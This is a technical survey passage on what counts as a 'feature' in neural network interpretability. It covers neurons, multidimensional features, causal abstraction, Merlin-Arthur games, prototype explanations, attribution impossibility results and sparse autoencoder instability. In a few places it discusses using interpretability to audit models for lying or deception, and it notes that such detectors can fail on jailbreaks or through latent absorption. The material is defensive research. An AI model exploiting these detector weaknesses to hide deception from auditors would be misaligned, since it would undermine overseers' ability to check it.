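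Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective when tested only on the tokens that the router sends them. The same study found that, in two such models, grouping the same tokens by similarity, without the router, made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity may therefore come from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

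Other critics object to the optimism of Cammarata's essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's inner workings. Hilton's figure could be right even if neurons are clean, because knowing what every part of a machine does is not enough to know how the machine works.

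Individual neurons may represent features even if models use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress extra features into the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not into MLP neurons. She argues that if superposition were everywhere, interference would cause too much noise. The toy model that Elhage and colleagues used is consistent with this view, because its hidden layer has no nonlinearity and so resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons.

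The findings could still fail on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave oddly, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. An auditor cares most about such cases, because a neuron's description that held on ordinary web pages would be of little use for safety if the neuron did something else during a jailbreak.

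### Features that need more than one dimension

The residual stream's axes have no special status, so researchers who study it can't simply switch to treating neurons as features. But they can drop the assumption that each feature is a single line.

The days of the week show why this might help. If a network stored them along one direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, then Sunday and Monday would be far apart although they are neighbours. On a circle, day k can have the position

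p(k) = (cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7)),

and "four days later" is a turn of about 206 degrees whichever day one starts from. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found circles of this kind for days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also studied questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Changing the position on the circle inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B affected the answers, which is evidence that these models use the circle to do the arithmetic.

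Any two directions span a plane, so this definition needs a rule for when a plane is one feature. Engels and colleagues count a plane as one feature only if no change of axes splits the plane into parts that vary independently or never occur together. In the four-pixel network, the plane of h1 and h3 fails this test because the two units depend on different pixels and vary independently, so the plane contains two ordinary features. A circle passes because its two coordinates constrain each other, so that if one is 1, the other must be 0.

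Chris Olah took up the question in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He concedes that *Toy Models of Superposition*, of which he was an author, had confused two claims in its definition of a linear representation. One is that each feature has a single dimension. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two things:

- Features combine by addition.
- Making a feature more intense multiplies its contribution by a number and leaves its meaning unchanged.

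Only the second claim matters much to Olah. A circle can satisfy it if feature i contributes r(i) × p(i), where p(i) is a point on the circle and r(i) is the intensity. Moving around the circle then changes which day the network represents, and moving outwards from the centre changes how strongly it represents that day. Olah expects most existing methods would need little change if some features turned out to have several dimensions. But if features did not add and scale in this way, researchers would have to start again on basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights.

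A circle with seven days can also be described as seven directions, one for each day, and a sparse autoencoder could give each day its own latent. If Monday's value along its own direction is 1, Sunday and Tuesday have values of 0.62 along it and the other days are negative, so a threshold of 0.7 would isolate Monday. Olah accepts that any such feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones. But seven separate latents don't show the order of the days or that one rotation handles them all.

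He suggests looking at the points between the days. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the circle is probably continuous. If the points between the days represented nothing in the model, or if the same rotation did not have the same effect from every starting day, seven directions would describe the circle just as well.

Olah also warns against keeping only the few dimensions in which a curve looks neat. Nearby points on a curve are almost parallel, so a network that needs to tell them apart may bend the curve through extra dimensions. Apparent noise around a clean circle may be this bending. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that can break lines correctly in text of fixed width. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters already in the current line. It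 stores this count along a rippled curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, rotate the curve to compare the count with the line's width. Learned latents cover the curve in overlapping stretches, each active for a range of counts, so a list of latents describes the same curve in small pieces.

The scaling condition can also fail outright. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of tokens. Some of the networks stored each position's token at its own order of magnitude. Scaling a contribution in these networks changes which position it refers to, which violates Olah's definition. No direction or flat subspace isolates a single position. The result doesn't show that large language models learn such codes.

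### Features as variables in an algorithm

The definitions so far look for structure in the activations first and ask later what the network does with it. Causal abstraction reverses the order. A researcher proposes an algorithm, and a feature is the part of the network that holds one of the algorithm's variables. The standard test, the interchange intervention, comes from Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*:

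1. Write down an algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network and has named intermediate variables.
2. Choose the part of the activations that supposedly holds one of these variables.
3. Run the network on one input, the source, and record that part.
4. Run it on another input, the base, but overwrite that part with the recorded values.
5. Work out what the algorithm would output if the variable had its value from the source and everything else came from the base. Compare this with the network's output.

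The share of pairs in which the two agree is the interchange accuracy.

One hypothesis is that h1 holds the variable "pixels 1 and 2 are both lit". With 1100 as the source and 0001 as the base, the activations change from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), and the network outputs class 1. The algorithm predicts the same output, and its predictions match the network's outputs for all 256 pairs of images.

A wrong hypothesis can also score well. Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 holds "pixel 1 is lit". With 1000 as the source and 0100 as the base, the algorithm has pixels 1 and 2 both lit and predicts class 1. But h1 is 0 for the source, so the network outputs class 0. Only 40 of the 256 pairs expose the mistake, because most swaps change neither output, so the wrong hypothesis has an interchange accuracy of 84 percent. A single mismatch refutes the claim that the algorithm describes the network exactly,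 but a high average is weak evidence for it unless the test includes enough pairs in which the swap should change the output.

A variable can be spread across several neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024) train a rotation of a layer's axes until swapping one or more of the new coordinates has the predicted effect. In the four-pixel network, "a lit pair anywhere" lies along (1, 1, 1), and swapping that component makes the output follow the source in every case. The direction (1, 2, 3) fails because swapping its value from 0000 into 1100 removes that component but leaves 1100 in class 1.

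Even a rotation can find variables that the network doesn't use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes. The network could have two extra hidden units, one that copies the fifth pixel and has no effect on the output, and another that is always 0 but would raise the score for class 1 if it weren't. Swapping along the diagonal between them, from a source with the fifth pixel lit into the base 0000, sets both units to 1/2. The second unit then pushes the output to class 1, as if the network relied on the fifth pixel. One can catch this by swapping each unit separately and checking whether the path that carries the effect is ever active in normal use.

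### When the map may be nonlinear

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the variables to lie along straight axes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm fits any network under fairly general assumptions.

An absurd algorithm for the four-pixel images shows how this happens. P is 1 if an odd number of pixels are lit. Q is 1 if the image is odd and in class 0, or even and in class 1. The output is class 1 if exactly one of P and Q is 1. This gives the right class for all 16 images, and each combination of P and Q occurs in four images.

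| P | Q | Images, in positions 1 to 4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0000, 0101, 1001, 1010 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0011, 0110, 1100, 1111 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000 | 0 |

The map replaces each image with its P, its Q and its position in the row. To swap P from the source 0111 into the base 1100, we keep Q = 1 and position 3 but change P from 0 to 1. The table then gives 0100. The network puts this image in class 0, as the algorithm predicts. The algorithm's prediction is correct for every pair, so the interchange accuracy is 100 percent.

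Yet the network can't be using P. Its hidden layer has the activations (0, 0, 0) for both 0000 and 0001, so it has already lost the difference between odd and even. The table passes this test because whoever filled it in knew the class of every image. No swap of a direction or flat subspace of the pixels could pass for all pairs.

Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in practice. Their task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Language models with random weights can't do this, but when Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on such models, they still reached 100 percent interchange accuracy for an algorithm that solves the task.

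The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the parity table, but the result then depends on the linear representation hypothesis, and linear maps would miss a code like the one in the recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues. Slightly more complex maps would capture such codes, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the maps should be allowed to be.

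*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the problem to generalisation and prediction. A researcher who had seen only 12 of the 16 images could not fill in the rest of the parity table without working out each class separately. With the direction (1, 1, 1), the researcher could make a prediction for every image in advance. A map's failure on inputs left out of its training is therefore evidence against the proposed variable, even if the map was perfect on the others.

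The experiment with random weights also suggests a control, which is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map scores as well there, the score is no evidence that training produced the variable. If it scores worse, that still doesn't show that the trained network uses the variable, because the map may rely on other structure that training produced.

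## How the choice of features changes what can be guaranteed

A guarantee must hold in every case that meets its assumptions, while a test score only shows how a method did on the cases tested. The table lists the strongest guarantee for each definition of a feature and shows whether that guarantee concerns the data, the model or a person's understanding.

| Definition | Strongest guarantee | What it assumes | What it costs | What it concerns |
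|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the input, with a Shapley value | No other additive scores have the same three properties | A fixed division into parts and a rule for filling gaps | Up to 2^n coalitions for n parts | The model, on filled-in inputs |
| Anchor | Very probably, a precision of at least 0.95 | A distribution of altered inputs | Seconds to minutes per prediction | The model, on altered inputs |
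| Sufficient reason | The prediction can't change | A small network, or a tight limit on how far pixels move | Up to hours, and often hundreds of pixels | The model |
| Set of inputs, in the Merlin-Arthur game | A lower limit on average precision | A low κ and a capable Morgana | Training three players | The data |
| Answer to a question, or concept in a bottleneck | The prediction depends only on the answers or concept scores | Nothing, since the design ensures it | A list, often labels, and usually some accuracy | The last step of the model |
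| Direction | About k² log m dimensions are enough to read m features | At most k features are active at once | Nothing for a particular model | What a layer could store |
| Neuron | Its contribution is exactly its activation times a fixed vector | Nothing | Thousands of neurons per prediction | The model |
| Subspace or causal variable | An algorithm predicts the result of every swap | A limit on the map, such as linearity | A run for every pair of inputs | The model, on those inputs |

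No row in the table covers how well a person understands the model. Evidence of that comes from experiments with people, such as the one in which Ribeiro and colleagues asked students to predict a model's output.

The rows are hard to compare directly because they differ in so many ways. But in two cases, researchers kept the type of guarantee the same and changed only the kind of feature.

### The Merlin-Arthur game over concepts

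Wäldchen and colleagues had played the Merlin-Arthur game over the pixels of handwritten digits. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, play it over concepts. Their classifier for photographs has three steps:

1. CLIP compares the picture with 10,000 short phrases that are common in image captions, and gives each phrase a similarity score. This part, the concept extractor, stays fixed during training.
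2. Merlin picks 32 of the scores to help Arthur, and Morgana picks 32 to mislead him.
3. Arthur, a small neural network, sees only the chosen scores and names a class or answers "don't know".

In the pixel version, the provers pick 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-100 picture, or 1,000 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a picture from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. The table also includes CLEVR-Hans3, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects and has a different extractor, and COCOLogic, which contains photographs classified by logical rules about their contents. The last column gives the accuracy of a ResNet, a standard image network, on the whole picture.

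| Dataset | Completeness, pixels | Soundness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, concepts | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.6% | 99.99% | 98.9% | 100.00% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 96.31% | 83.3% | 99.99% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 99.65% | 67.0% | 99.94% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 97.70% | 75.4% | 97.87% | 65.8% |

Soundness is high everywhere, partly because "don't know" counts as sound. Completeness differs greatly, but the change of features explains only part of the difference. The concept version also uses CLIP, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. Each CLIP score depends on the whole picture, while a pixel gives only the colour of one point, so 32 scores provide much more evidence than 32 pixels.

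Turan and colleagues also trained a classifier on all 10,000 scores without provers, and it reached 86.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 77.1 percent on ImageNet. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from CLIP, and restricting the classifier to 32 scores chosen in a game lowers accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 on ImageNet. A fairer comparison would let Arthur in the pixel version also use CLIP to process the visible pixels.

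On ImageNet, the concept version scores 9 points below the ResNet-50 and slightly below an ordinary concept bottleneck with a linear second part, which reached 68.6 percent. Allowing 64 concepts instead of 32 raises its completeness only to 69.0 percent. However, it trains in about five hours on one graphics processor, compared with three days for the pixel version.

Training Arthur with Morgana is as necessary here as it was with the digits. Without her, completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9 percent on CIFAR-100 and 10.4 percent on ImageNet.

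### Whether the precision bound still applies

Switching to concepts makes the game practical for photographs, but it makes the features' precision harder to check. Estimating a feature's precision requires finding other inputs that contain it, and two photographs almost never share even one of CLIP's long decimal scores exactly, let alone 32. The same would happen in the four-pixel case if the camera recorded brightness to ten decimal places. A reading of 0.7342918056 for pixel 1 would probably occur in only one image, so its measured precision would be 1, even though it wouldn't help identify other images of the class.

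Turan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that the bound is easiest to evaluate for discrete encodings of moderate size, such as the one they use for CLEVR-Hans3. They add that κ, the term for how unevenly features are spread over the classes, and α, the term for Morgana's skill, can't in general be estimated from data. They give Morgana and Merlin the same architecture, as indirect evidence that Morgana is strong enough. They treat the theorem as motivation for the method and report only completeness and soundness.

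They suggest that κ is at most the number of concepts Merlin selects. This would be right if each concept were a separate feature, but Merlin's feature is a whole selection of concepts. The general rule is that κ is at most the number of features in one input. A picture with 10,000 scores contains about 10^92 selections of 32, so the rule gives no useful limit here.

Having many classes causes another difficulty. The theorem covers two classes, so Turan and colleagues apply it to one class against all the others. On ImageNet, only one picture in 1,000 belongs to a given class. A feature that reveals nothing then has an average precision of

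0.001² + 0.999² = 0.998,

because nearly any two pictures agree in not belonging to the class. The theorem's lower limit can't exceed the completeness for the class, which averages 0.67. So even with κ = α = 1 and perfect soundness, the theorem typically guarantees less than an uninformative feature achieves. It would guarantee some mutual information only if completeness for the class were above 99.9 percent on ImageNet, or 99 percent on CIFAR-100.

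The bound is useful for CLEVR-Hans3. It guarantees that Merlin's features provide at least 0.83 of the 0.92 bits needed to tell whether a scene belongs to a given class, assuming that the three classes are equally common, results for each class are close to the average, and the soundness term is negligible.

Even this guarantee would be about the data, including any false clues in them. Turan and colleagues also trained on scenes in which a false clue, such as the colour of a cube, was correlated with the class. The concept version classified 99.4 percent of similar scenes correctly, but only 94.2 percent of scenes without the clue. An ordinary nonlinear classifier on the same concepts dropped less, from 98.7 to 95.0 percent. When the training data included 105 scenes without the clue, the concept version's drop shrank to 2.3 points, compared with 4.3 for the ordinary classifier.

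### Sufficient reasons over prototypes

A sufficient reason fixes some values of the input so that the prediction can't change, and the same definition works for values inside a network. Switching from pixels to hidden units can make a reason shorter or longer, depending on the image. In the four-pixel network, h1 = 1 alone guarantees class 1 for the image 1110, whereas a reason in pixels needs two pixels. For 0101, which is in class 0, two dark pixels are enough, but a reason in hidden units needs all three to be 0.

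*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to ProtoPNet, an image classifier. ProtoPNet converts a picture into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. It compares every patch with a set of prototypes, which are patches from training pictures. A prototype's activation is its similarity to the patch that matches it best, and each class score is a weighted sum of these activations.

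Soria and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented classifier of penguins. They named the prototypes only to make the example readable.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

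Suppose a picture scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. ProtoPNet explains its decisions by listing the most active prototypes. If the list has one entry, it is "royal beak, 8", which implies that no other activation is above 8. But another picture could have the same activation for the royal beak, along with activations of 6 and 7 for the emperor's beak and neck. Its score for emperor would be 137, so the same explanation would also fit a picture classified as emperor.

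The first algorithm by Soria and colleagues adds prototypes to the list until this can't happen. After each addition, it gives the unlisted prototypes the activations that would most help a rival class. With only the royal beak listed, the others can be anywhere from 0 to 8, and the worst case is 216 for emperor against 120 for royal. Adding the next most active prototype, the emperor neck patch at 3, limits the rest to 3. The worst case is then 81 for emperor against 95 for royal, so the prediction is certain. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because its low activation limits how high the emperor score can be.

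A second algorithm uses distances between patches and prototypes. If a patch is at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 10 from another, the triangle inequality puts the patch between 8 and 12 from the other. A tighter variant treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype, then finds a smaller sphere that encloses the points where those spheres meet. The algorithm adds patch-prototype pairs until the prediction is certain, then removes every pair that isn't needed to keep it certain.

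Neither algorithm needs a solver, because both only calculate limits and compare class scores. The guarantee also covers every picture whose encoding meets the condition, however much its pixels differ from the original's, whereas the pixel verifiers for larger networks allow only tiny changes.

In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extend the method to other prototype networks and report run times. The table shows averages for Oxford Pets (37 breeds of cats and dogs) and CUB (photographs of birds). An item is one prototype in the rows marked "by activation" and a pair of a patch and a prototype in the other rows.

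| Network and method | Pets, items | Pets, time | Birds, items | Birds, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, by activation | 99 | 0.1 s | 314 | 1.0 s |
| ProtoPNet, triangle inequality | 7,869 | 106 s | 1,950 | 214 s |
| ProtoPNet, spheres | 733 | 3.1 s | 1,349 | 2,447 s |
| PIP-Net, by activation | 131 | 1.6 s | 18 | 1.0 s |

A second is far less than the minutes or hours that the pixel methods often needed for much smaller pictures. But this speed depends on the algorithm and the network. For two other prototype networks, both distance methods ran out of time on the birds. PIP-Net's training favours a last layer in which most weights are zero and none are negative, so most prototypes can't affect a given class. That may explain its short lists for birds.

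However, these explanations lose much of what makes an explanation useful. Few people would read a list of 314 prototypes. In the 2025 experiments, guaranteeing a wrong prediction for a bird took all 98,000 pairs of patches and prototypes, so the explanation excluded none of them. As with pixels, the condition fixes exact values, so it will hardly ever apply to another photograph. Because the calculated limits are conservative, a list may also contain items that aren't needed to guarantee the prediction.

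Soria and colleagues conclude from the average sizes that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading. This is convincing for birds, where the average was 239, but less so for cars, where correctly classified pictures needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may often have been enough. They also concede that explanations with thousands of items are arguably too big for people to use, and that a prototype isn't guaranteed to match a human concept.

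### The gap between a concept and its name

Both guarantees apply only after a network has turned the picture into scores, and neither covers whether those scores are named correctly. Swapping the labels "fedora" and "rodeo" in the finished concept verifier would make the explanations wrong without changing its completeness, soundness or precision.

Suppose a four-pixel extractor has a concept named "pixel 1 lit", but its detector responds to any lit pair. Merlin can send this concept's value for every image, and Arthur will always be right. Completeness, soundness and precision are perfect. But for the image 0110, the explanation is that pixel 1 is lit, which is false.

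The ImageNet results contain a milder case. For pictures of cowboy hats, Merlin chose "fedora" about 30 times out of 32. A fedora is a different hat, so the score for "fedora" evidently responds to hats more generally. For candles, his five most frequent choices were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". The first two nearly repeat the class name, and it isn't obvious what the last two contribute. Turan and colleagues deliberately left class names in the vocabulary, noting that Arthur never receives the true class and that Merlin still has to select informative scores. That is a fair defence of the accuracy, but saying that a picture shows a candle because it resembles the word "candle" explains very little.

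Morgana can't close this gap. It can only select among the scores that the extractor produces and can't change the picture, so a soundness of 99.99 percent doesn't protect against small pixel changes that would shift CLIP's scores. The direct remedy is to have people label pictures for each concept and measure how often the extractor's scores match the labels. This is feasible for ten signs of arthritis on an X-ray but would be very expensive for 10,000 phrases. The result would also be a test score for the labeled pictures, with no guarantee about new ones.

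### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Shapley values come with a proof that they are unique, and readers may take this as assurance that the scores describe how a model responds to its input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that they need not. Their main theorem covers every scoring method with two properties:

- The scores add up to the output for this input minus the average output over a baseline, such as the training data. (Bilodeau and colleagues call this completeness, but it is unrelated to completeness in the Merlin-Arthur game.)
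- If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the input being explained.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and gives an applicant a 60 percent chance of repaying a loan when the average over all applicants is 50 percent. Because the feature scores have to add up to the difference, income must have a score of 0.1. But this score doesn't show the applicant whether a slightly higher income would help, because it would be 0.1 whether the model's output rises or falls near the applicant's own income.

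The theorem generalises this. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. Suppose a user wants to distinguish models whose output rises with a feature from models whose output falls. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of recognising a model of the first kind, and the sensitivity the same for the second kind. For any rule based on the scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

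and tossing a coin already reaches 1.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in the relevant way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this second condition. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, so grouping pixels into patches doesn't avoid it.

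The theorem doesn't cover the four-pixel network, because its pixels are only on or off, but the network's scores can be misread in the same way. In the image 1100, switching on pixel 3 leaves the image in class 1, even though the pixel's Shapley value of −1/8 might suggest that the switch would help class 1.

Trained networks may not be the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether changing it would change the output much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image features were single pixels, which rarely matter much on their own, so these tests don't show how well scores for larger patches would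 have done.

Some guarantees are still possible despite the theorem. If the model is linear, the scores recover its behaviour exactly, and for a sufficiently small change to a feature, the gradient gives the right answer. A user can also skip the scores and query the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of 1 percent in the output when features move by up to 5 percent. For one feature, a formula by Bilodeau and colleagues gives a sensitivity above 90 percent with five random queries and no false alarms. For ten features, it takes about 20,000 queries. If the number of queries keeps growing at this rate, 20 features would need some 200 million, so repeated querying works for a few large patches but not for thousands of separate pixels.

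*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if the models consistent with it form a less complex class than the models consistent with the prediction alone. Complexity here means how well a class can fit random labels. By this standard, neither SHAP scores nor anchors are informative about decision trees in general, and gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general. These explanations become informative if the developer also discloses that the model is simple, for example that the tree is shallow. For gradients, it also helps if the developer attests that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

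This result is consistent with the finding that students accurately predicted a model's output after seeing anchors, since they worked with particular models trained on ordinary data and could decline to answer. The result matters more for an auditor, who can't assume that a company's model is simple.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what happens when a developer retrains a model. If two features are closely correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, one training run may rely more on the first and another on the second. A ranking of features by importance must then either change between runs or be wrong about one of the models. They propose averaging the scores over many runs and reporting such features as tied. This makes the ranking stable, but in effect it treats the tied features as one.

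## Whether a network has one correct set of features

Caraker and colleagues showed that a retrained model may rely on different features, but a single trained network might still have one correct set. Realists think the network follows an algorithm whose variables are its features, so a method either finds them or gets them wrong. Pragmatists think features are whatever vocabulary serves a purpose, so two researchers with different purposes can use different features without either being mistaken.

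The dispute matters for safety. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the hope of listing all of a model's features and using the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. Such a check needs a complete list, but on the pragmatic view there is no fact about when a list is complete.

### From memorised cases to the parts of an algorithm

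Lawrence Chan, who used to work on mechanistic interpretability, argues that features form a spectrum. At one end, a feature is a single memorised input. In the middle, it is a case, meaning a group of inputs that the network treats alike. At the other end, it is a computational primitive, a variable that the algorithm uses.

His example is a network that classifies pictures of red or blue objects shaped like eggs or cubes. One can describe it with two features, colour and shape, or with four, one for each combination of colour and shape. If the data consist of 20 pictures, one can also use 20 features, one per picture. All three descriptions can fit the network's behaviour on those pictures.

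The four-pixel network has the same three levels. Over the eight images of class 1, its hidden units take six patterns: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1).

| One feature for each | Features | Average number active per class-1 image |
|---|---|---|
| Class-1 image | 8 | 1 |
| Pattern of hidden activity | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden unit | 3 | 1.5 |

The eight image features can't be recovered from the hidden layer, because 1100 and 1101 have the same activations there. The other two vocabularies both reconstruct the activations exactly, but sparse autoencoder training favors the six patterns if there are enough latents. Each latent then represents a whole case instead of a part. The image 1110 gets its own latent, so the list of active latents no longer shows that 1110 and 1100 share a lit pair.

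A realist would say that the three hidden units are the correct set of features here, but even that is debatable. The output depends only on h1 + h2 + h3, so one could equally say that the algorithm has a single variable, the number of lit pairs.

Chan sees some value in case analysis. Software testers divide possible inputs into groups that should behave alike and test one member of each, and an interpretability researcher can do the same with a model. Memorised features can also be right, since a model has probably just memorised facts such as celebrities' birth dates. But he concedes to the realists that a description whose features differ from the network's own will probably generalise differently from the network.

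He also doubts that anyone has found true primitives outside small networks trained on artificial tasks, and they are hard to find even there. In the network that adds numbers on a clock face, researchers first reported that one block multiplies sines and cosines. Chan later guessed that it does this by approximating squares. A further study found that the block approximates an integral.

### What happens when the dictionary grows

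Nobody knows the true parts of a language model, so researchers compare dictionaries of different sizes. One latent in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower latents in a larger dictionary, an effect known as feature splitting. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

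In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a "canonical" set of features, one that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). Most of their tests used eight autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test completeness, they took latents from a dictionary of 1,536 latents and added them one at a time to a dictionary of 768. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Adding a latent usually improved the reconstruction if its similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. One of these latents responds to the phrase "make sure".

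Researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 writing directions of a large dictionary. It described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. However, the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so they may not fully capture many of the latents.

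Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries leave things out, large ones contain compounds, and researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

### Latents with holes in them

Feature splitting can be harmless. A latent for words beginning with L may split into one for capital L and one for lowercase l, both easy to recognise. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse variant, in which a latent seems to represent a general feature but fails to activate on seemingly arbitrary examples.

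One latent in the Gemma Scope collection responds to words that start with S, but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" is active instead, and it has absorbed the general feature, so its direction points slightly towards "starts with S". That component is about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent is about five times as active on this word, so it adds a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the right first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from it, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

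They reproduced the effect with four artificial features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent stayed off whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The autoencoder could then represent both features with one active latent instead of two and reconstruct the input equally well.

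The same can happen in the four-pixel network. Suppose an autoencoder has the three hidden units as latents, plus a fourth latent for the pattern (1, 1, 0). The fourth latent can represent image 1110 by itself and image 1111 together with the third latent, which lowers the average number of active latents from 1.5 to 1.25. But the latent for "pixels 1 and 2 lit" is now active for only two of the four images in which both pixels are lit. Its precision is still 1, so nobody would notice the problem from the images that activate it.

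Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. An auditor who relied on one latent to detect deception would therefore need to check which kinds of deception other latents had absorbed.

### Different random seeds

The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on the random values it starts from. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on a layer of the language model Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 latents, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They paired the latents of the two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if their reading directions and their writing directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 percent were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a run's latents had no match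 in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents had good explanations, so a single run probably misses features that people would find meaningful.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but about half the latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs and about a tenth in at most 5 percent. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because a match required only the writing directions to agree. The models and dictionary sizes also differed.

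Switching off a set of stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents more often responded to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region. If a model stores the days of the week on a circle, for example, two autoencoders might both recover the plane of the circle but place their latents at different points around it. They tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

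In GPT-2, the unstable latents also covered a similar space from run to run. But the effective dimension of that space was about 60 percent of the layer's, so it constrains the latents much less than a plane would.

### Training for consistency

How much the latents vary depends on the training method. The table shows Gerasimov and colleagues' results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents.

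| Variant | Active latents | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with an L1 penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 87.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

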